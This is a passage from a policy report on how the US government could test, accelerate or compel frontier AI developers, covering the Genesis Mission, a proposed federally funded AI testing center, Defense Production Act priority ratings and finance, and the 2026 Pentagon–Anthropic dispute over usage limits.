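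The department turned this into a standing body, the Genesis Mission Consortium, on February 9, 2026. By July 22 it included all 17 national laboratories, five NNSA plants and sites, and 41 companies, nonprofits and philanthropies, according to the Department of Energy (2026). Its members had committed more than $800 million in cash, computing credits, access to AI models, cloud services and expertise. Companies often value noncash contributions at list price, so the cost to them was probably lower.

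Federal money for the Genesis Mission goes mainly to research projects. The Department of Energy announced nearly 300 of them on July 22 (Department of Energy, *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects*, 2026). Los Alamos and Sandia lead 13, according to Horwath's *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission* (2026), which puts the whole mission at $5 billion. On October 8 the department added 12 larger awards totaling $159 million, or about $13 million each (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards*, 2026). They include a simulation of a fusion device, led by the company Commonwealth Fusion Systems, and a project at Fermilab to design chips for extreme environments.

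All of this speeds up science that uses AI, but it is not a program for testing frontier models. Developers benefit indirectly, by gaining users, difficult problems to work on and working relationships with the laboratories. Those relationships could make it easier to set up testing quickly.

They could also make the testing less trustworthy. Suppose a laboratory uses $20 million of free computing credits from a developer and then has to report that the developer's new model is dangerous. Its staff may report honestly, but outsiders would have reason to doubt it. According to Idaho's slides, the department also plans to train the mission's own AI on the laboratories' scientific data, and a developer might fear that what testers learned about its model would help to build the government's. The rule against using privileged access to compete with private firms gives some protection, but it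 is unclear whether a free government model for scientists counts as competition. The laboratories should keep their testers separate from both the fundraising and the model building, and publish what each developer has contributed.

The mission may also have to compete for money within the laboratories. In an interview with Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, the mission's director, Darío Gil, disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to the mission.

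### Creating a center for frontier AI

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes that the Commerce Department sponsor a new FFRDC, the National AI Laboratory. It argues that no federal institution has the necessary flexibility, scale and technical depth. The rules leave Commerce with this sequence, in which the durations are rough estimates except for the legal minimums:

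1. Commerce checks that no existing source can do the work well enough, and defines the mission clearly enough to separate it from work that private evaluators could do. (Two to four months.)
2. It notifies the White House science office and publishes a notice asking for comments at least 90 days before it issues the contract action. It can skip the notice if Congress has ordered the center by law.
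3. It holds a competition to choose a university, nonprofit or company to run the center. (Six to twelve months.)
4. The Commerce Secretary approves the center, and the two sides sign the sponsoring agreement. (One or two months.)
5. The operator hires staff, equips a secure site and obtains clearances. (Six to twelve months.)

The Pentagon, Homeland Security and NASA must also report to Congress and wait 60 days before they spend defense appropriations on running a new center. This requirement doesn't cover Commerce or Energy, which is a small advantage for the federation's plan.

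NIST announced its plan for a federally funded cybersecurity center in April 2013 and signed the contract with MITRE about 17 months later, in September 2014. MITRE already ran other centers and had staff with security clearances. A new operator would need longer, so two years from first notice to first classified test is a reasonable guess. In that time, a frontier developer would have replaced its model several times.

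Other approaches are quicker but provide only part of the benefit. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes enlarging CAISI instead. That would avoid the competition for an operator, but the testers would be federal employees on federal pay. The National Science Foundation (NSF) and DARPA, working with CAISI, also planned to launch AI Forge in summer 2026, a forum in which a nonprofit brings together frontier developers, universities and the intelligence community. A forum can agree on research problems, but it is poorly suited to holding a company's model weights.

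Any of these would fall far short of the single government-run AI project that *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) examines, because the developers would keep building their own models.

### What AT&T did at Sandia

The FAR allows an industrial firm to run an FFRDC through a separate unit. The best-known company to do this without profit was AT&T, then the telephone monopoly, which began running Sandia before the rule existed. Sandia started as the part of Los Alamos that engineered nuclear weapons for production. By 1949 the University of California, which ran Los Alamos, wanted to give Sandia up. President Truman wrote to the head of AT&T, offering the company "an opportunity to render an exceptional service in the national interest."

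AT&T agreed to run Sandia on the condition that it would take no profit or fee. Its manufacturing arm, Western Electric, set up a subsidiary called Sandia Corporation, which took over on November 1, 1949. The government owned the site and paid the costs, and AT&T supplied managers and the engineering methods of Bell Labs, its research arm. The arrangement lasted until 1993. The companies that have run Sandia since then, including the current operator, Honeywell, have earned fees.

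AT&T may have been rewarded for running Sandia without a fee. Months before Truman's letter, the Justice Department had sued to separate Western Electric from the company. In 1953 the Defense Department urged a settlement, citing AT&T's defense work, and in 1956 AT&T settled and kept Western Electric. Nobody can show that Sandia decided the outcome. Still, a frontier developer that ran a public laboratory without a fee would build goodwill with officials who also decide on its export licenses. Those officials should expect other companies to notice.

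Sandia shows that a company can manage a public laboratory for decades if the government covers its costs and the mission attracts good people. But AT&T sold no nuclear weapons and, as a regulated monopoly, had a steady income and few competitors. A frontier developer that ran a center to test frontier models would be evaluating its competitors' models and learning their secrets, which the conflict-of-interest rule is meant to prevent. Sandia is a better precedent for work that doesn't involve evaluating competitors. For example, a developer could run a center that builds the secure chips and enclaves that SL5 needs, and license the designs to everyone. For testing, a nonprofit or university with no stake in any developer is the obvious choice.

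### Pay, ceilings and dependence

The main practical objection is that a center could not hire the right people. Federal law caps what the government will reimburse a contractor for any one employee at somewhat under $700,000 a year. That is several times what most federal testers can earn, so a center would recruit more easily than CAISI does, but it is far below what developers pay their leading researchers, including stock. Agency heads can make narrow exceptions for scientists and engineers, and a sponsor that is serious about testing frontier models should use them for perhaps a dozen posts. The rest of the staff could be good engineers who want interesting work and access to models they could not see elsewhere.

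Congress also limits the total staff-years that the defense centers may work each year, recently to around 6,000. A new defense center for AI would have to take its share from the others unless Congress raised the limit. A center sponsored by Commerce or Energy would not face that limit, though it would still depend on annual appropriations.

The center's dependence on its sponsor matters more in the long run than pay. The federal government supplied about 98 percent of the money for research at FFRDCs in both 2015 and 2020, and businesses supplied less than 1 percent in 2020, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *R&D Spending at Federally Funded R&D Centers Holds Steady in FY 2025* (2026). This funding helps keep a center independent of developers but makes it dependent on its sponsor. If an administration wanted a model released quickly, or wanted a reason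 to restrict a company it disliked, the center would be under pressure to comply because its sponsor decides on its renewal. To reduce this pressure, two or three agencies could share sponsorship, which the rules allow as long as one takes the lead. The center could also publish its testing methods, so that outsiders could notice if its standards changed from one company to another.

Sponsors can become dependent as well. The rules require the government to keep enough expertise to judge the center's work. If CAISI handed all its testing to a contractor and its own specialists left, nobody at Commerce could judge the quality of the contractor's reports. CAISI's leadership is already unsettled, so this could happen sooner than the federation's proposal assumes.

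Defenders of FFRDCs have good reason to cite their continuity, since many centers have outlasted every official who set them up, but a long-term mission does not guarantee that a center will last. In August 2025 the Commerce Department moved to take back $7.4 billion from Natcast, a nonprofit that the Biden administration had created to run chip research. Natcast was not an FFRDC. The FFRDC rules would have given it some protection by requiring a review and an orderly transfer or closure, but they cannot make a later administration keep funding a center.

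On balance, a new center is worth starting only if officials expect to need classified testing for ten years or more, which seems likely. It cannot help with the models developers are about to release. The existing laboratories are the better choice for those, and the work they do now would show what a new center should specialize in.

### When Developer X would accept a center

Suppose officials ask Developer X, the invented company, to let a weapons laboratory test its unreleased model for nuclear and cyber skills. X already plans to let CAISI test the model on X's own machines. Classified questions need a copy at the laboratory, and X's executives would worry about that copy more than about the test. They might accept on these invented terms:

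| Issue | X's condition | Would the government agree? |
|---|---|---|
| The copy | It runs on an isolated machine, X sees the access logs, and the laboratory deletes it within 30 days of the last test | Probably, though staff would have to censor classified details in the logs |
| Testers | Each signs an agreement that X can enforce, and does no work on competing models for a year | Probably, for a team of 15 or 20 |
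| Rivals | The laboratory offers the same tests to every frontier developer and reports results in the same form | Yes, but it cannot force rivals to take part |
| Money | The government pays the laboratory; X pays only for its own engineers | Yes, if the agency has a budget for it |
| Results | X's cleared staff see the findings when the sponsor does, and X gets ten days to respond before any agency acts on them | Only with an exception for emergencies |
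| Timing | If testing has not started within 30 days, X may release the model | Reluctantly |

The negotiation could fail over the condition on results. The laboratory has to disclose its affairs to the Energy Department, and the Energy Department can tell the Commerce Department, which issues export controls. To remove that risk, X needs the Energy Department, and preferably Commerce, to sign the contract along with the laboratory.

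X's 1,000 foreign nationals could not enter the classified part of the laboratory, but most would have no reason to. Until its clearances came through in October, X would have to rely on an unclassified summary of the findings.

If the tests went well, the two sides could expand them by adding new subjects or by leaving a permanent copy of each new model at the laboratory. X should resist leaving permanent copies unless the laboratory's security matches X's. Ending the arrangement would be simpler than closing a center. The laboratory would finish its last test, delete the weights and certify in writing that it had, and its testers would go back to other work.

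## Speeding up development with priority orders and public finance

The Defense Production Act (DPA) can help a developer that is short of chips, electricity or money, through priority orders under Title I and public finance under Title III, as long as Congress keeps the Act in force. A laboratory can test a model but can do little about these shortages.

Companies often welcome this help. In *A DPA for the 21st Century*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Baker (2021) calls use of the DPA "friendly" when officials work with industry to determine what is needed. He suggests giving the government's needs priority for chips and cloud computing, and thinks officials might one day have to steer energy to server farms.

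### How a rated order works

Priority ratings are routine. GAO's *Defense Production Act* (2025) counted more than 2.5 million from fiscal 2018 to 2024, or roughly 1,000 a day, on orders that included military aircraft and ships.

The Commerce Department runs the priority system under part 700 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The system has two ratings, DO and DX. DO orders take precedence over unrated orders, and DX orders take precedence over both. Commerce can also issue a directive that overrides either rating. A rated order must include the rating, a code for the defense program it supports, a specific delivery date ("as soon as possible" does not count), an authorized signature and a statement that the supplier has to follow the rules.

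The supplier must accept or reject a DO order in writing within 15 working days and a DX order within 10. For emergency preparedness orders, officials can shorten the deadline to 12 hours when a hazard is imminent and to six hours once it has struck.

A supplier can't refuse a rated order because it has already promised the goods to unrated customers. If it can't meet the delivery date, it must reject that date and offer the earliest one it can meet. It must do the same if the order would delay rated orders of equal or higher rank that it accepted earlier. It may refuse an order outright in five cases:

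- The buyer won't meet the supplier's regular terms of sale or payment.
- The supplier doesn't sell the item or perform the service.
- The supplier makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in two years.
- The buyer makes the item itself. (This doesn't apply if the buyer is the US government.)
- Filling the order would violate another Commerce Department rule or order under the Act.

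The own-use exception matters in AI because some cloud companies design chips for their own data centers. A company that had never sold such chips could refuse to sell them to another developer. If it had sold 10,000 in the past two years, it would have to accept rated orders for at least that many.

A company that accepts a rated order must place rated orders with its own suppliers for whatever it needs to fill that order, and those suppliers must do the same with theirs. In practice this sometimes fails. According to GAO, the Pentagon found that companies did not always understand how to pass ratings on. A rating also has no legal force over a factory abroad. It can give a developer a larger share of the chips that an American designer gets from Taiwan, but it can't make the Taiwanese factory produce more.

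### Sixty-four servers for Developer X

Suppose Developer X needs 64 servers with 512 AI chips to run its model on a classified Pentagon network. The installation is due in April, and the Pentagon will fund it only if a red team tries and fails to copy X's model weights in January. An ordinary order would take ten months, so X asks for a priority rating in early September.

X can't rate the order on its own, because the servers are equipment for X's own use, not parts of a product it delivers. Under eCFR's *Requests for priority rating authority*, it has to apply to Commerce, and it needs a sponsoring agency because it has no rated contract yet. It also has to accept that the government won't cover any cancellation charges. All the dates and quantities below are invented, except the two 15-working-day deadlines.

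| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 (a Monday) | X applies for a DO rating, and the Pentagon sponsors the request |
| 29 | Commerce approves; X sends a rated order to a server maker, with delivery due on day 150 |
| 43 | The server maker accepts, a week before its deadline on day 50, and places a rated order for 512 chips |
| 64 | The chip company accepts on the last day allowed |
| 95 | The chip company ships 512 chips that it had promised to other customers |
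| 150 | X receives the servers in early February, about five months sooner than without the rating |

The rules don't specify which unrated customers have to wait. Suppose the chip company makes 20,000 chips a month and has promised 15,000 of one month's chips to a cloud company and 5,000 to a startup. Taking all 512 chips from the startup would cut its delivery by a tenth, while taking them from the cloud company would cut that delivery by about 3 percent. The chip company would probably protect its larger customer. The fairest solution would be to delay everyone later in the queue by less than a day.

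A rated order for a training cluster of 50,000 chips would be far more disruptive, because it would use up two and a half months of the same company's output. It would also be harder to justify, since a buyer can't use a rating to get more than it needs for an approved defense program, and a general-purpose training run is not obviously part of one.

Transformers raise a harder version of the same problem. Large ones can take years to arrive, and a factory makes few of them. Moving a data center up the queue might therefore delay a utility that is replacing a failing unit, which would hurt the people who depend on that utility.

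Customers whose orders are delayed by a priority-rated order have little recourse. Under 50 U.S.C. 4557, nobody owes damages for an act that results directly or indirectly from obeying an order under the Defense Production Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. In 1976 a federal appeals court overturned a verdict against the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas, which had delivered airliners late to Eastern Air Lines while giving precedence to military work for the Vietnam War. The protection would not cover delays that a chip company would have had without the rated order. The supplier also can't charge the customer with the rated order extra for going first, so it has no premium it could use to compensate the delayed customers.

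### Operation Warp Speed

The best-documented use of ratings to speed up a new technology is Operation Warp Speed, the 2020 program to develop and manufacture Covid-19 vaccines. Officials told GAO that by December 2020 they had placed ratings on 18 supply contracts for vaccine companies. Fortune (2021) reported that a review by the health news service KHN found at least 23 vaccine-related contracts that used the Act. By December 2020 the program had also obligated nearly $14 billion. The money probably did more than the ratings, because it let companies build up production before they knew whether their vaccines worked.

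According to *Covid-19 vaccine supply chains and the Defense Production Act* (Bown, 2022), the government put priority ratings on its contracts with vaccine makers and with some of their suppliers, and the vaccine makers passed ratings further down the supply chain.

Shortages continued anyway. Vaccine companies told GAO they waited 4 to 12 weeks for items that usually shipped within one week, because of worldwide demand. Officials also helped speed up deliveries of equipment and imports, and listed the critical supplies that the six vaccine candidates had in common. Such a list is useful because ratings of equal rank don't determine which of two rated buyers is supplied first. Under the regulation, the supplier then fills the order with the earlier delivery date, or the one it received first if the delivery dates are the same. If officials gave DO ratings to Developer X and three of its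 rivals, all four would again compete for the same chips, and only unrated customers would be worse off.

Gregory Gillette, the program's senior counsel, told DVIDS, the Pentagon's media service, that officials approved ratings only after considering the second- and third-order effects, and that companies could use them only for US government orders. Patients who needed other drugs were still affected. In December 2020 Horizon Therapeutics ran short of Tepezza, a drug for an eye disease linked to thyroid problems, because government-ordered vaccine production had displaced it at a contract manufacturer, and supplies did not resume until the spring. In March 2021 the head of the Serum Institute of India, a vaccine maker that supplied many poorer countries, complained that American use of the Act was holding up filters and bags the institute needed.

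The official figures count what the government received but not what other customers lost, so they can't show whether the gain outweighed those losses. For example, GAO reported in November 2020 that suppliers had delivered nearly all of about 181,000 ventilators on rated contracts. According to GAO's *COVID-19* (2021), the Department of Health and Human Services had little experience with the Defense Production Act before the pandemic and, by the end of 2021, still had no plan for using it in future emergencies.

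Operation Warp Speed is an imperfect precedent for AI. Vaccine officials had a target number of doses, so the priority ratings could end once companies had made them. AI developers always want a larger training run, so officials would have to choose an end date themselves.

### Public finance under Title III

A rating can't increase production, but money can. The U.S. Code's *Expansion of Productive Capacity and Supply* (2023) contains the Title III powers.

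| Tool | What the government does | Main conditions | Use for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan guarantee | Promises to repay a private lender if the borrower can't | Borrower can't get credit on reasonable terms and provides security worth at least 20 percent of the loan | A small transformer maker, but not a developer that investors are eager to fund |
| Loan | Lends directly | Money not available privately on reasonable terms | The same |
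| Purchase or purchase commitment | Buys a product, or promises to, for up to ten years | Product is essential, industry won't provide it in time, and the purchase is the most cost-effective practical option | Secure chips that no private customer will order first |
| Subsidy | Covers the high cost of a domestic raw material, or a temporary rise in transport costs | President finds that supplies would otherwise fall | None for a model or chip |
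| Government-owned equipment | Installs its own equipment in a private facility | President finds that this will aid national defense; the owner takes on some environmental liability | Security hardware in a developer's data center |

The President must personally make the findings for purchases and purchase commitments. For loans and guarantees, the heads of agencies with delegated power can make the findings, according to the Congressional Research Service. Loans and guarantees also need an appropriations act that covers their cost and limits the total.

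The $50 million threshold applies to all the aid for one shortfall, so officials can't avoid it by splitting an award among several companies. Above that amount, they must notify two congressional committees and wait 30 days. Purchases and similar awards also need an act of Congress. But the President can waive these requirements during a national emergency, or by finding that a shortfall would severely impair national defense, so the threshold does little to limit a President who wants to exceed it. Biden used the waiver in 2023, and Trump used it for a series of energy findings in April 2026.

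A purchase commitment would suit the secure chips that SL5 requires. Suppose a chipmaker would design one if it were sure of selling 10,000 at $40,000 each. The government could promise to buy any chips that private customers did not, and might pay nothing. The Act still counts the whole $400 million as an obligation against the DPA Fund, which pays for Title III, so officials would have to set the money aside at the start.

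### Carry-over and the $30.4 billion request

The Fund can carry no more than $750 million into a new fiscal year, and any excess returns to the Treasury. The cap excludes money already obligated and money Congress appropriated during the year that is ending.

The cap would matter a great deal if Congress granted the Pentagon's request of about $30.4 billion for fiscal 2027. The request includes $6.8 billion for critical chemicals, $6.4 billion for strategic materials and $5.6 billion for missiles and munitions, according to the Congressional Research Service. Congress has appropriated at least $13.1 billion for DPA activities since fiscal 2020, so the request is more than double that total.

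Unless Congress waived the cap, officials would have to commit all but $750 million of the new money by the end of fiscal 2028, or nearly $15 billion a year. GAO valued all Title III investments from fiscal 2018 to 2024 at about $3.2 billion, less than half a billion a year. Spending at 30 times that rate would leave little time to check whether a factory could get private finance or whether an AI supplier's security was good enough.

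### The 2026 energy projects

In 2025, Congress set aside $1 billion for DPA purchases, to be spent by September 30, 2027. The White House and Republican lawmakers wanted it mainly for fossil-fuel projects, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). The Energy Department's announcements include up to $425 million for 13 coal-fired power plants, up to $75 million for a coal export terminal in Oakland, up to $50 million for transmission in Virginia and West Virginia, and $42 million for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. In October Trump added $150 million to raise gasoline and diesel output, though experts doubted it would lower prices, as CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* reported. Together these total up to $742 million, about three-quarters of the $1 billion.

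None of these projects is an AI data center or a dedicated power supply for one. The closest is the transmission project, which should add about 290 megawatts of capacity that any customer on those lines could use. Data centers elsewhere may benefit a little if the coal plants keep running, along with every other user of the grid.

However, Trump has signed a finding, which AI companies could use, that grid infrastructure, including transformers and transmission lines, is essential to the national defense. The Energy Department could probably rely on it to pay for a transformer factory. That would shorten the wait for both data centers and utilities, whereas a rated order would only change which buyers get transformers first.

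### Equity as the price of aid

The government has recently taken shares in companies it supports. In July 2025 the Pentagon bought $400 million of stock in MP Materials, a rare-earth mining company, for a stake of about 15 percent. It later announced stakes of 10 percent in Trilogy Metals and 40 percent in a smelting venture with Korea Zinc (Press 2026, *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department's Equity Stakes*).

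The legal basis for these equity stakes is doubtful. Press argues that the Pentagon has never stated one and that the likely candidates don't justify the stakes. MP Materials' securities filings do cite section 303 of the Act, the source of the purchase power, but that section lets the President "make provision" for purchases and production capacity and doesn't mention shares. Besides capping the size of such stakes, H.R. 7688 would allow them only if the company couldn't raise equity privately on reasonable terms, and would require the government to sell them as soon as commercially feasible.

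A frontier developer would probably fail that test, because private investors are already competing to buy in. Trump has talked of taking stakes in AI companies anyway, so officials might ask for shares in return for something other than money, such as faster permits or priority on chip orders. But a priority rating costs the government almost nothing and the regulation sets no price for one, so officials would seem to have no basis for asking for shares.

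A good argument for equity is that taxpayers should share the gain if public money helps make a company extremely valuable. But a stake would also give the government a financial interest in the results of its own tests. Suppose Developer X were worth $40 billion and the government owned 10 percent. If CAISI found a dangerous flaw and the share price fell by a fifth, the government would lose $800 million on paper. The testers might ignore that loss, but the officials who decide what to do with their findings would be under pressure to consider it. A royalty on sales to the government, or a loan that X repaid with interest, would bring in money that didn't depend on the share price.

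### Market distortion and industrial capacity

Libertarian critics object to most of this. Grabow argues that an ever-wider definition of national defense has let both parties subsidize favored industries. Scott Lincicome, also of the Cato Institute, writes in *Will Anyone Stop America's Creeping Socialism?* (2026) that government stakes in companies are already leading to misallocated capital, politicized business decisions and corruption. DeHaven (2026) warns in *President Trump’s Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill* that future officials could use government ownership to impose partisan or moral agendas on the market.

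The energy projects are evidence for the first complaint. Roll Call reported that officials announced several of them in October alongside Republicans in competitive races, weeks before the midterm elections. Vice President Vance announced the refinery expansion in Texas on a trip to campaign for a Senate candidate.

Defenders of the Act reply that markets don't pay companies to keep spare capacity for a war or to make a product with no commercial customers. Baker suggests, for example, that guaranteed purchases could create an American rival to ASML in extreme-ultraviolet chipmaking machines. Nadia Schadlow of the Hudson Institute wants to reboot the Act to rebuild industrial capacity. But she finds that the Pentagon's DPA offices are often short of staff and lack the expertise to judge many projects, which is a good reason to doubt that they could spend $30 billion well.

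Both sides have a point. Frontier AI developers can raise billions privately, so public loans to them would mostly replace private money. The case for public finance is much better for their suppliers, such as factories that make transformers and makers of secure chips whose benefits go largely to the public. Officials should therefore use Title III for suppliers and save priority ratings for small, urgent orders with a clear defense use, like X's 64 servers.

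### Signs that speed has outrun security

Developer X's order has a useful checkpoint because the red team tries to copy the weights in January, before the servers arrive in early February. If the team succeeds, the Pentagon can withhold the installation money, and X must then tell its suppliers that the rating no longer applies. Officials could also decline to rate any delivery scheduled before X is ready to protect what will run on the servers. The regulation supports this because it bars buyers from using a rating to get goods earlier than they need them.

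Officials who are accelerating a developer should watch for these signs:

- **Computing arrives before protection.** X installs new chips while its security is below the level that officials have set for the model.
- **Waivers pile up.** A senior official waives one security milestone to save a delivery date, then waives the next one too.
- **Access spreads.** The number of people who can read the weights rises from 40 as X opens new sites, or X loses track of how many copies exist.
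- **Repairs fall behind.** X has more serious flaws left open at each release than at the one before.
- **All the ratings go to computing.** X and its sponsors never ask for a rating on security hardware, even when it is late.

The first sign alone should be enough to pause further ratings, because a stolen model can't be recovered, while a delay can be made up later. The others need some judgment, since one waiver may be sensible and access may spread because X has hired more security staff.

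A pause would give foreign rivals time to catch up, as some officials will point out, but they have to weigh that against what a thief would gain from faster development. If public help brought X's next model forward by two months and its weights were easy to steal, a foreign government could also have the model two months sooner.

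## Ordering an unwilling developer to supply

In the example above, Developer X asked for its priority rating. The same title of the Defense Production Act (DPA) covers companies that refuse to deal with the government, and in February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use it against Anthropic. Officials dropped the threat without issuing an order, so no court has ruled on whether the Act would have authorized one.

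### Three powers in one sentence

Congress put three powers into a single sentence of 50 U.S.C. 4511(a), which the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders* reproduces.

| Power | Key words | What officials can do | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority | Chosen contracts "shall take priority" | Move an order to the front of a supplier's queue | Roughly 1,000 ratings a day in recent years |
| Compelled acceptance | "require acceptance and performance" | Make a company take an order it would rather refuse | Part of every rated order, but rarely used on a company that objects |
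| Allocation | "in such manner, upon such conditions, and to such extent" as the President thinks necessary | Decide who gets a material, service or facility, and on what terms | Common in the Korean War, barely used since |

The limits of compelled acceptance are the least clear. Congress attached it to the priority power with the words "for the purpose of assuring such priority". On a narrow reading, officials can use it only to have their orders filled first for products a company already sells. On a broad reading, any company "capable" of doing the work must accept the order. Baker finds that the text supports either reading. The government has taken the broad reading in its statements, even for products that a company doesn't normally make, but he thinks Congress should have been explicit if it meant that. The nearest precedent is Trump's March 2020 instruction to make General Motors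 accept orders for ventilators. General Motors was already working with a ventilator company, so nobody tested the question in court.

During the Korean War, officials used the allocation power to ration metals such as aluminum and copper. Accounts of its use since then differ. Baker found only one use, the designation of airliners for military emergencies, while Rozenshtein counts the pandemic orders that redirected medical supplies as uses of the Act's broader powers. Part of the difference may come from an April 2020 rule that FEMA issued under both the priority and allocation powers to hold back exports of masks and gloves. The Korean War record is a poor guide to allocating access to an AI model, because nobody has done that and Congress added "services" to the allocation power only in 1991.

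The Defense Secretary holds only some of these powers. The Commerce Department lets the Pentagon place rated orders. But under the current executive order, the Pentagon's own Title I authority covers water resources, while Commerce's covers most industrial goods and services. To allocate an AI service, the Pentagon would need Commerce or the President to act.

### The dispute of February 2026

The dispute began in fall 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Anthropic's model, Claude, on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon had always barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Pentagon officials told Anthropic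 to drop all its restrictions, and the company gave up most of them but kept those two.

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the Pentagon to include "any lawful use" terms in every contract for AI services within 180 days. On February 24 he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave it until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise, he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the DPA to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

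Amodei publicly refused on February 26. Around noon the next day, Bloomberg Law's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026) still described the DPA as central to the dispute. At 3:47 p.m., 73 minutes before the deadline, Trump told every agency to stop using Anthropic's products. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation instead of a DPA order.

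Anthropic still faced some compulsion to supply Claude, because the Pentagon needed up to six months to replace it. Trump warned that he would use "the Full Power of the Presidency" if Anthropic did not help during that time. He named no statute, and Amodei had already offered to help with the transition.

The Pentagon mainly argued that a supplier's executives should not decide how the military fights, because Congress, the courts and the chain of command already limit it and the executives are not accountable to voters. Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026) take this argument seriously in *The Compulsion Paradox and the Pentagon-Anthropic Spat*, along with the worry that rivals such as China accept no similar limits. Allowing *any lawful use* also leaves every existing law in force.

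Officials had practical complaints too. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, told the court that Anthropic's leaders had described a system in which officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a limit. A commander facing incoming drones has no time to do that. Michael also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. More generally, *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that once defense contractors build a model into their systems, the government has good reason to care whether its developer is dependable.

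Anthropic replied that its two limits were narrow and came from its knowledge of the model. It did not think Claude reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and it feared that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. Amodei said the company had never objected to a particular operation, and he had told officials that it did not object to the one Michael cited. On the day of the designation, OpenAI announced a Pentagon agreement that, according to its chief executive, included similar principles on surveillance and the use of force. Lee and colleagues ask whether the Pentagon objected to the limits themselves or to a supplier's independent control over them.

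The Pentagon's position is a good reason to buy from another company, which the court agreed it could do, but a weaker reason to force Anthropic to sell, because Hegseth said at the February meeting that many other vendors had never raised such concerns. The Pentagon's best practical argument concerned the real-time calls, though Anthropic had offered them as a way to get exceptions to otherwise absolute limits.

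### Faster access to an existing product

The legal strength of an order depends on what it demands. The mildest demand is for quicker access to something a developer already sells. Suppose the fictional Developer X sells an older model over the internet, and its servers can handle 10,000 requests a second. If the Pentagon placed a rated order for 500 requests a second, X would have to serve those first, and other customers would lose up to 5 percent of capacity at busy times.

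X would have few good arguments against the order. The major questions doctrine, which requires clear congressional authorization for vast powers, would help X little because Congress clearly authorized this kind of priority. X would also have little basis for claiming that the government had taken its property, since it would receive its usual price, and Baker notes that nothing in the Act makes a company accept less than fair market value. A free-speech claim would also be weak, since X would express little of its own views by selling an existing service to one more customer.

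X could, however, refuse an order for the unreleased model on two grounds. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance and rejection of rated orders* (2019), a supplier may refuse an order for "an item not supplied", and no customer can buy the model. X could also invoke the own-use exception, because its engineers use the model themselves. Its position would weaken in September, when it plans to offer the model to trusted partners.

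Commerce can also override these exceptions, which apply "unless otherwise directed by Commerce". X would then have to argue that the Act itself does not let officials compel a company to sell a product it has not put on the market. The government would reply that X is plainly "capable" of supplying a model it already runs. A court might accept that argument for a small order, but Congress never clearly said that the power covers unreleased products.

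### The same model without contractual limits

The Pentagon's most likely demand in February was for the same Claude model on different terms. The government could argue that removing a usage policy leaves the product unchanged. The court's later findings support that argument, because Anthropic's limits were purely contractual. The company could not enforce them through the software, see the military's prompts or shut down a deployed model.

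Anthropic would argue that its two limits are part of the service, so Claude without them is a product it doesn't sell. The regulation on rated orders also helps Anthropic because it lets suppliers refuse buyers who won't meet their "regularly established terms of sale". Anthropic had included both limits in every version of its Pentagon policy.

Government lawyers would probably turn to the DPA's allocation power, where the words "upon such conditions" give them more room. Rozenshtein thinks that broad wording arguably favors the government, but Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who has studied how the DPA applies to AI, told him that neither side has "a slam dunk".

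Commerce's rules make allocation harder than the statute alone suggests. Under the eCFR's *Allocation Actions*, officials can use allocation only when priority orders cannot meet defense needs or would cause a severe and prolonged disruption to the economy. They must spread the burden fairly among suppliers and have a written plan that covers the effects on the civilian market. An order aimed at the one company that refused, when others were willing to sell, would be hard to justify under these rules.

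The rules also bar a supplier from imposing new terms after it receives an allocation order. Anthropic could argue that its old terms therefore continue. The government's best reply is that this rule stops suppliers from discriminating against an order but does not stop officials from writing conditions into it. Commerce could also amend the rules, but a judge would be suspicious of a change made to win one dispute.

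If Anthropic invoked the major questions doctrine, the government could argue that its demand covers only one military customer's contract terms and is far smaller than a nationwide tariff. It could also cite Justice Kavanaugh, who wrote in 2025 that the Supreme Court had not applied the doctrine in national security cases. But he wrote only for himself, and Anthropic could answer that a power to rewrite any company's terms of sale would be vast even if officials first used it on just one.

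In August, the district court found that the designation violated the First Amendment because it was retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. Anthropic could have made the same claim against a DPA order issued in the same week as the designation, even if the statute allowed the order.

An order of this kind would matter mostly for future models. The military already had working copies of Claude, and Anthropic could not switch them off. But unlike ordinary software, those copies could be improved only by replacing them with a newly trained model, so Anthropic's main leverage was that it could withhold the next one. An order limited to the current model would soon lose its value, but extending it to every successor would make it much broader and harder to defend.

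### A retrained model

A developer can also train a model to refuse certain tasks. An order to remove that training would require new work, since engineers would have to gather examples, train the model on them and test the result. Lee and colleagues argue that the retrained model would be a fundamentally different system, whose behavior might be unpredictable in the situations that matter most.

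The statute's text gives the government some support, because Congress defined "services" to include the development of a critical technology item, and retraining could fit that definition. Officials could also argue that making special versions is part of Anthropic's business, since it already makes Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers.

The company's reply is stronger here than in a dispute over terms of sale. A model with its safety training removed is most naturally described as "an item not supplied". A court would also want clear evidence that Congress meant to let officials redesign a product, because a power to direct how AI companies train their models would have enormous economic and political significance. Joel Dodge, an expert on industrial policy, says in Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*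 that the government has never used the Act to force a company to make a product it considers unsafe.

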